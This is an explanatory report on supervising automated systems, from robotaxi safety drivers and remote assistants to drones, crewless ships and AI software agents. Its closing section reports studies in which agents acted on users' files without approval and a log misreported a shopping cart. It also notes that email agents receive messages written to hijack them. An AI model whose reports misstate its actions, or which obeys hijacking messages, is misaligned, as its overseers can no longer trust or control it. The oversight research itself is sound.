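Before removing the human, companies usually test with a safety driver, an employee who watches and can take over. The crash rate in these tests reflects the system and the human together. Suppose the system alone would crash once every 100,000 miles and the safety driver prevents nine out of ten of those crashes. The tests will average one crash per million miles, and crashes will become ten times as frequent when the company removes the safety driver.

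Companies can estimate which collisions a human prevented by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) uses this method and covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with safety drivers and 65,000 miles without. It reports 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, 29 of which happened only in simulation, so a count of actual collisions would have missed more than half. The simulated count is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

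Safety drivers can also make a system look worse if they take over needlessly and cause a crash. And if they always handle the difficult moments, the car never has to complete its own safe stop. Supervised miles help find faults and can justify a small driverless trial on easy streets, but only driverless miles measure the risk directly.

### The safety case in Regulation No. 185

No manufacturer can drive 275 million driverless miles before it has permission to start. The draft UN Regulation No. 185 relies instead on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the parallel global regulation, describes a safety case as structured claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

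For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car will not hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van. It could argue that the car always passes parked vans slowly enough to stop, and support this with braking tests, track trials with dummies, and thousands of simulated variations. An assessor can then challenge each step, perhaps by asking whether the simulated children run as fast as real ones. Authorities may also demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have audited safety management for the system's whole life and show that their virtual tests are credible.

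The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, and no method counts as better than another.

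Neither "competent and careful" nor "unreasonable risk" has a numerical threshold, so two manufacturers could imagine different drivers and both win approval. Regulation No. 157 is more specific about some hazards. Its guidance on cars that cut in uses a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, originally suggested an overall figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers could use another measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

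A regulator could approve a car on its safety case and publish a crash rate that the fleet must then stay below. It should require the safety case as well as a number because a numerical limit on deaths would be hard to enforce at approval, when nobody could yet know whether a new system met it. An average can also hide a specific defect, since a fleet could have few deaths overall and still fail to stop for school buses.

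Regulation No. 185 requires much of the data this would need. Manufacturers must monitor their cars in use and report how the cars perform, and each car must store safety-relevant data. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such reports can expose a weak safety case before anyone is hurt. If a manufacturer assumed one emergency stop every 50,000 miles and its cars make one every 5,000, it has to revise its safety case.

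### Who takes over the responsibility

A robotaxi company takes on most of the human driver's other duties by running the fleet. It cleans the sensors, updates the software, deals with the police and handles claims. Private owners have no company to do this unless the law or the manufacturer's terms provide one. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised self-driving car will need a company that is responsible for how it drives.

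Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers in Austin with no staff on board, but Tesla still tells owners to supervise FSD in their own cars. A good record for the robotaxis would therefore not mean that owners may look away.

### How Waymo and Tesla removed their staff

Waymo removed staff from its cars in stages. In November 2017 it announced that its minivans were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. At first an employee rode in the back. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report over that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

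Tesla has moved much faster. It launched its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without monitors in "a few" cars (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). In March, Electrek used crowdsourced data to count about 35 cars with monitors in Austin and only one without, which drove in a small part of the area.

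Tesla had removed the human monitors from its whole Austin fleet by June, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source. On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. It brought the Cybercab to Dallas in November and plans to start in Miami on 10 December, according to 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

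Removing monitors quickly doesn't by itself show that Tesla was careless, since a later entrant may need less time. But Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 800,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor on board, when the company began removing monitors.

### What the crash records show

Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is very probably at least 85%. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent.

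Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but this doesn't complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described, because the cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Human crash statistics include vehicles whether or not they were to blame, so a fair comparison has to include this crash too.

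Safety advocates dispute the comparison because some Waymo cars are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt, The Verge Today reports. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that empty cars are unlikely to explain such a large reduction. Its figures support that reply, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and the number of people in the Waymo makes little difference to whether a pedestrian is hurt.

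The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. This argument is weak because the strength of the evidence depends on how many crashes one would expect over the distance Waymo has driven, just as a poll's accuracy depends on the number of people interviewed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

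The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the same streets, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. This comparison shows the effect of replacing average driving, but not that Waymo matches a competent and careful driver. Waymo has used a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

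The percentages also depend heavily on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive but not for the time of day. The comparison covers surface streets with hardly any snow, so it can't be extended to motorways or northern winters.

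Tesla's record is much shorter. Its robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, and Fortune (2026) put their crash rate at about four times one human baseline and eight times another. The higher ratio seems to rest on a mismatch, because its baseline of one crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate for crashes, while a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so counting vehicles gives a higher human rate. A fairer comparison would use the 2022 figures on Waymo's page, 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles.

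| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions, Tesla's figure | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Even the fairer figure probably exaggerates the difference, because robotaxi companies must report very slight contacts, whereas about 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. But Tesla's monitors presumably prevented some crashes. Electrek concludes that the system's crash rate would be worse without them, which is likely, though nobody outside Tesla can say by how much.

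In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" included every minor collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the collision rate of one per 127,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's own figure for human drivers. The distance is therefore too short to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, even for minor collisions.

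Cybercabs then had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026). Without mileage and severity data, that count doesn't show whether they crash more or less than human drivers do. On the public evidence, Waymo has a strong case for driving without onboard staff on the streets where it now operates, but Tesla hasn't yet made a strong case for its own cars.

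### When the occupant cannot intervene

Monitoring is optional when a person may watch and take over but has no duty to, as in a level 4 car with a steering wheel. It is unnecessary when watching would not make the trip meaningfully safer. It is impossible when the person has no controls or can't see the road. Amazon's Zoox robotaxis have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, so a passenger could not supervise one even if the software were poor. The lack of controls therefore doesn't show that the car never needs help.

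An occupant with controls can also cause harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car would crash once every million miles by itself, and an alert occupant would prevent half of those crashes. If that occupant also grabs the wheel needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of those grabs causes a crash, then over two million miles the occupant prevents one crash and causes two, on average. The balance gets worse as the car improves, because there are fewer crashes to prevent but a nervous passenger may grab the wheel just as often. A button for requesting that the car pull over avoids much of this risk and still lets a passenger end the trip.

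NHTSA's 2026 proposals partly reflect this reasoning. US safety standards are written for vehicles with a human driver, and on 26 June the agency proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a passenger could interfere with the system by pressing the pedal, accidentally or on purpose. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, using onboard equipment rather than relying solely on outside commands. The existing rules would still apply to cars with manual controls.

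Other proposals would remove the requirements for a gear display, windscreen wiping and defrosting in cars without manual controls. One would allow turquoise lamps to show that a car is driving unsupervised. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). By early December the agency had proposed changes to six standards. The old standards apply until it issues final rules, which Morrison said would come soon.

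Zoox asked for an exemption from those standards, while Tesla certified that its Cybercab already complied (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). On 30 July, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years, though Zoox still needs state and local approval before charging for rides (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification on the day the service began, partly to establish whether Tesla had treated some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla had until 30 October to respond, and no outcome was public by 3 December.

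The American proposals for cars that nobody can drive are compatible with Europe's new requirement for systems that watch the driver, because the European rule applies only to cars that people drive. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026), however, presents the two as opposite answers to the same question.

A bigger concern is that the US has proposed new brake rules before finishing its standards for driving performance. The brake proposal ensures that a car can stop when its software commands it to, but not that the software will give the command when it should. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* promises separate standards for driving performance. The agency has begun pilot tests at junctions, but those standards are still in development. On the day of the brake proposal, it also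 withdrew a planned voluntary programme that would have offered exemptions to companies that reported more data, because it expected few to join. NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, but mostly after a fault has appeared on the road.

### What should bring the human back

Evidence about a driverless car applies to the software version and conditions it was gathered under. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another. The new UN rules exclude systems that keep learning while in use, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, so manufacturers can at least test each version before releasing it. Waymo says it assesses every release this way.

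If every update invalidated the earlier evidence, no fleet would ever accumulate 275 million miles of valid evidence. A reasonable compromise is to carry over the evidence for whatever has not changed, rerun past failures with the new version, and release that version to a few cars first. Those cars should carry safety drivers if the update affects how the system detects or avoids hazards. The same caution should apply to new sensors and new weather. For example, a company that has driven only in warm cities should begin its first snowy winter with safety drivers.

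A cluster of incidents is harder to judge, because some clusters occur by chance. At Waymo's rate of about 3 crashes causing death or serious injury in 271 million miles, the chance of two or more in a given stretch of 10 million miles is about 1 in 180. But the company has driven 27 such stretches, so there was roughly a 15% chance that at least one of them would include two or more. Two crashes with the same cause are much stronger evidence of a fault than two unrelated ones.

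Repeated errors can also matter before anyone is hurt. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district counted about 20 incidents in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined, and later recalled the software. The request was sensible because it would have removed the risk for a few hours a day while engineers worked on the fault.

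Narrowing the operating domain in this way is often better than putting a human back in the car, because a safety driver would have to stay alert for a fault that might appear once in thousands of miles. When the fault is serious and its limits are unclear, the cars should stop driving themselves altogether. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the pedestrian was dragged. When the company returned to public roads in other states in 2024, its cars had people at the wheel.

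## Watching from a distance: robotaxis, drones and ships

Robotaxis have no driver, but people still help them from a distance. If a parked lorry blocks its lane, the car can send pictures to an employee hundreds of miles away, who suggests a way round. People also oversee delivery drones and crewless ships remotely. Some of these people must watch all the time, like a driver using level 2 assistance, while others wait until a machine alerts them.

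### Driving, advising and following the fleet

A remote driver steers and brakes over a mobile data link, and so has the same duty to watch as a driver in the car. Germany has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, in a five-year trial. In remote assistance, a person gives the car advice or permission while the car does all the driving. Staff who monitor a fleet track the location and condition of many vehicles, look for problems such as a lost connection, and talk to passengers or the police.

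| | Who starts the contact | Who controls the vehicle | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | The company or the remote driver | The remote driver | A fraction of a second, and less at higher speeds |
| Remote assistance | The car, or sometimes a passenger | The car, which may reject the advice | Seconds, or longer if the car has stopped somewhere safe |
| Fleet monitoring | The staff, or an automatic alert | The car, though staff may tell it to stop or change route | Seconds to minutes, depending on the problem |

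In early 2026, seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks cannot steer or brake them. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

Waymo's staff work in much the same way. According to Waymo's letter, they answer questions sent by the cars, usually within seconds, then return to a common pool to take the next request from any car. They do not follow particular cars or look for moments to intervene.

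Tesla gives its staff more control. They can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance, and as a last resort they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Delay matters much less at these speeds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the letters, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 4 metres in that time at 30 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

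### What remote assistance can miss

A remote assistant can help only if the car detects that it needs help. If a car misclassifies a red light as green and drives on, it sends no request, and nobody in the office is watching for the mistake. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace a supervisor in a car that doesn't reliably detect hazards. It suits a car that can detect when it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

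A remote assistant's answer can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office points out that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The companies' assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car asks a question because it cannot interpret the scene, it is much harder for it to check the answer, and the assistant's judgement may be the only safeguard.

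Vigilance research applies less directly to this job than to supervising a car, because a request alerts the assistant when attention is needed. The difficulty is more like that of a level 3 takeover, since the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. But the car has often stopped by then. According to Motional's letter, its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges.

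Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published evidence of how the accuracy of its assistants' answers changes during a shift.

### What the companies disclosed

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, although some would have been parked or charging. About half of the assistants worked in the Philippines.

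The table draws on the companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way and does not include the time a person needs to read a request and respond.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
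| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | More than one centre in the United States | At worst 333 |

Markey's office regards Waymo's overseas staff as a safety risk, partly because of the longer delay. The delay is a weak objection to remote assistance, because an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a person takes several seconds to answer, but it would be a serious one if the staff were driving.

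The other objection is that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines may not know American roads well enough, because they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and that only specialists based in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. A test on the rules that matter to the job would be better evidence of their knowledge than either licence, but Waymo has not published its assistants' test results.

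Both Republicans and Democrats have raised this concern. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate overseas remote staff (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, asked NHTSA to investigate the industry and is preparing legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo says that the rate per mile has fallen and that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, but these percentages don't show how often its cars needed help.

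Waymo's totals set a rough limit on how often people can answer its cars' requests. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour on average. If each request took a minute, 70 people working without pause could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles. The true rate must be lower if a minute is right, but it could be higher if most answers take a few seconds.

Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that the company's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving.

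### How many cars one person can serve

If a car needs one minute of help after every 20 minutes of driving, each cycle lasts 21 minutes, so one person could in theory serve 21 cars. This would work only if no two cars needed help at the same time. In practice, two sometimes will, and one will have to wait.

A fleet of 100 cars that each make three one-minute requests an hour needs 300 minutes of help an hour, enough to occupy five people full time. If exactly five people were on duty, any random bunching of requests would create a queue that they would never have the spare time to clear.

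Call-centre planners use the Erlang C formula to work out how many more people they need. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that their lengths vary randomly around an average, and that every caller waits for an answer. For a load of A workers and a staff of N, the share of requests that must wait is

P = X / (S + X)

where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A), and S is the sum of Aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to N − 1. With A = 5 and N = 8, X is 25.8 and S is 128.6, so P is 25.8 / 154.4, or about 17%.

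| Staff on duty | Cars per person | Requests that must wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7 | 59% | 60 seconds |
| 7 | 14.3 | 32% | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 12.5 | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 4% | 12 seconds |

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on where the cars wait. A twenty-second wait is harmless in a parking bay but could be fatal on a level crossing. A company should therefore answer urgent requests first and design its cars so that their safety never depends on a quick answer.

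Larger fleets need fewer people per car because random peaks partly cancel out. With 1,000 cars making requests at the same rate, there would be enough work to keep 50 people busy on average, and a staff of 59 would keep the share of requests that must wait at about 15%. Each person would serve 17 cars instead of 12.5. This is a good reason for companies to pool assistants across cities, as Waymo does.

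### When every car asks at once

The formula fails when one event causes many requests. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 60 of the 100 cars ask for help within the same minute. The eight assistants can answer eight requests a minute, but ordinary requests take up five of those, so clearing the extra 60 at three a minute takes 20 minutes. If the outage also doubles the normal rate of requests to ten a minute, the assistants can't keep up, and the queue grows until the power returns or the company calls in more staff.

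A robotaxi waiting for help at a junction blocks those behind it, and they may then send requests for help as well.

In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut affecting about 130,000 customers. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

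Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed with more confidence. Reducing requests for help is better than hiring enough assistants for the worst day of the year, provided the cars' own decisions are safe. Zoox's letter describes other measures, including calling in more staff, moving work between centres and taking robotaxis out of service. These help when demand builds gradually but may be too slow for a power cut.

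Markey's office argues that cars that stop when they lose contact with an assistant depend on that assistant. The companies reply that stopping is the safe response. Both are partly right, because one stopped car may be safe, but a hundred could block fire engines.

### The remote duty in Germany, Britain and California

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every level 4 vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. Under sections 1e and 1f, the duties begin with signals from the vehicle:

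- If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre. The supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it.
- If the car signals that the automated driving must be switched off, the supervisor does so immediately.
- If the car reports a fault, the supervisor decides what road safety requires.
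- If the car has put itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor contacts the passengers and takes any necessary safety measures.

The car must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses the radio link. The Act does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise, so the operator and the authorities that approve the service decide how many supervisors are needed.

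In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys without a user-in-charge, the person in the vehicle who could take control. A licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during these journeys. This duty will fall mostly on a company, whereas the German Act assigns specific tasks to a person.

A car also fails the British self-driving test if it relies on someone watching it live from an office. Ministers still have to set much of the detail in regulations, and the licensing scheme is not yet operating.

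California puts more emphasis on the connection. As of early 2026, its rules for driverless testing required companies to continuously monitor each vehicle's status and communication link. This fleet monitoring requirement did not oblige anyone to watch the road. The rules also covered the training of remote staff, and according to Nuro's letter, the state reviews remote assistants based in California and lists them on the company's permits.

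Since July 2026, another California law has required driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that emergency workers can speak to the company's staff. If officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A fire or flood may bring many such demands while the cars are also sending a rush of requests, so companies need enough staff to handle both at once.

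### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The duty to watch is much stricter for most commercial drones in the United States. Under the aviation regulator's Part 107 rules, the pilot or a visual observer must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the operator has a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. They may wear glasses but cannot use binoculars or a video feed to meet this requirement.

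The person watching must know where the drone is and which way it is heading, look out for other aircraft, and make sure the drone endangers nobody. An observer can do this while the pilot looks at a screen, as long as the two can talk to each other. But the pilot must be able to see the drone, so a chain of observers cannot extend the flight beyond the pilot's sight without a waiver. Nobody may act as pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time.

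Keeping a drone in sight works for photographing a roof but not for inspecting 50 miles of power line. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, from sites with controlled access and within FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

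The proposal divides the observer's work between people and machines. A "flight coordinator" would oversee flights and intervene when necessary, while the drone would detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Operators would share flight plans through approved data services to keep their drones apart.

The pilot of a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would normally have to give way to a drone, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The exceptions would be near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

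DroneXL (2026) describes this as the most contested provision in the proposal. A small drone is hard to see from a moving aeroplane, so the pilot may be unable to give way in time. The FAA's approach has some logic, because a pilot can buy a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position, while a drone may have no reliable way to detect an aircraft without one. But it would move part of the duty to watch from the drone's operator to the pilot of another aircraft, who gains nothing from the drone's flight.

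Part 108 was not yet in force on 3 December 2026. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask about right of way and devices that broadcast an aircraft's position. It then missed a presidential deadline of 1 February for the final rule. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July, and Ryan gives 7 December as the deadline set by Congress. Until a final rule takes effect, operators still need a waiver or another specific approval to fly beyond sight.

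European rules already have a regular route for such flights. In the "open" category, for low-risk flights, the pilot must generally keep the drone in sight, and a pilot wearing video goggles needs an observer alongside to watch it. In the "specific" category, an operator can fly a drone out of sight after assessing the risks and obtaining an authorisation, or by declaring that the flight meets a standard scenario.

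In one standard scenario, a drone on a pre-programmed route over a controlled area in a sparsely populated place may fly up to 1 km from the pilot without observers. With observers watching the surrounding airspace for other aircraft, it may fly up to 2 km away, as long as it stays within 1 km of one of them. For longer flights, the operator must show another way to avoid collisions, and the requirements become stricter where crewed aircraft are more likely.

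Europe also takes a different approach to aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Authorities can designate areas called U-space, where drones use shared digital traffic services and crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make their position known electronically. This places a burden on those aircraft's pilots, but they can install a transmitter before the flight, whereas the American proposal might require a pilot to spot a drone in the last few seconds.

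### The lookout on a ship with no crew

At sea, Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (*COLREG*, 2026) requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times. The vessel must also use any other means that suit the conditions, such as radar. The purpose is to understand the whole situation and the risk of collision. South Africa's rules, published by acts.co.za, describe the task as keeping "a continuous state of vigilance".

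The rule applies to the vessel and does not mention a crew, but its drafters assumed that people on board would look and listen. Many legal scholars think that cameras and microphones can satisfy the rule. Others doubt that sensors can match a person's understanding of a situation, such as when a fishing boat's movements suggest that it has nets out.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary, took effect on 1 July, and applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and for it to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or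 no human* (2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) keeps Rule 5 of the collision regulations and adds to it. An autonomous ship should still comply with the regulations, and its navigation system should also monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, interpret it continuously, and predict what will happen next. The Maritime Executive, working from a February draft, described this as a complement to the standard lookout. The code leaves open whether cameras and microphones are enough to satisfy Rule 5.

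A ship with autonomous functions still needs a human watch, but remote operators may keep that watch from a control centre ashore, alone or with a crew on board. They should always be able and prepared to take over the ship's autonomous functions, which is a heavier duty than a robotaxi company's remote assistants have. Under the IMO code, watch duties should also be designed to keep people attentive, but the code gives no method for doing this.

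Operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control. This is more realistic at sea than on a motorway, since a ship at 15 knots takes 12 minutes to cover three nautical miles. But stopping is less of a solution at sea, because a ship without power drifts. The code therefore calls for fallback states planned in advance and anchors that the ship or its remote operators can release.

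Every ship should still have a human master responsible for it at all times. The master may work from the control centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Neves da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code does not settle civil or criminal liability. A master ashore who misses a warning could therefore face different consequences in different countries.

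A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing document for each one and an approved plan for sharing the watches. If it adds a second ship, the authorities may need to review the approval for the first. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but it treats any abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm. Operators should also be able to pass some of the ships' alerts to a colleague at another workstation. These provisions will help in a storm or a satellite failure only if a colleague is available.

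## Supervising AI software agents

An AI software agent can rewrite a program, answer email or make purchases while the person who gave it the task does something else. Its operational environment is everything it can read or change, such as a codebase, an inbox or a company's customer records. Unlike a driver, who can look directly at the road, the person sees this environment only through what the software displays. Watching an agent can therefore mean several different jobs.

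### One task, four ways of watching

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to stop cancelled orders from counting towards customers' bills. The agent reads the billing code, edits a function and runs the tests. It then runs a script that corrects the totals already stored in the database.

If a developer approves each action, the agent shows a prompt and waits before every step. The developer might see thirty prompts to open a file or run a test before a more important one, to run a script that changes records. That prompt may show the script's name but not which records it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects (some reports involved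 both).

If the developer follows a live log instead, the agent doesn't pause. The developer can interrupt, but the script may finish before they have read the log entry about it. The log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were two.

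A developer who reviews results sees the finished work, usually as a list of changed lines and a note that the tests passed. This review is the best chance to notice a wrong calculation before it affects customers, but by then the agent has already changed the database.

Under the fourth arrangement, the developer sees nothing unless an automated check finds an exception, such as an attempt to alter live customer records. A mistake in the billing formula would not trigger an alert, because the agent was supposed to edit that function.

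### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by how independently of the user their designers intend them to work, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level and role | What the user does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Controls the whole workflow |
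| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3, consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers and approves consequential actions | Answers when the agent asks |
| 5, observer | Reads activity logs | Uses an emergency off-switch |

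As with the SAE levels for cars, the designer chooses the human's role, and a higher level does not mean a better system. Even a very capable agent is at level 1 if it waits for instructions at every step. The approver resembles the fallback user of a level 3 car, because both can do something else until the system needs them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts this scale and cites the SAE levels as an example of how such scales can support regulation.

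The comparison with cars is misleading if readers take it to mean that a high-level agent doesn't need watching. A level 4 car feature is meant to stop safely without human help, whereas level 5 for an agent means only that its user has no way to steer it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they see a better case for using them in closed test environments.

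Unlike most car features, most agents also have no fixed operating domain. An email agent has to handle whatever people send, including messages written to hijack it. Some agents can discover new tools while working. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change.

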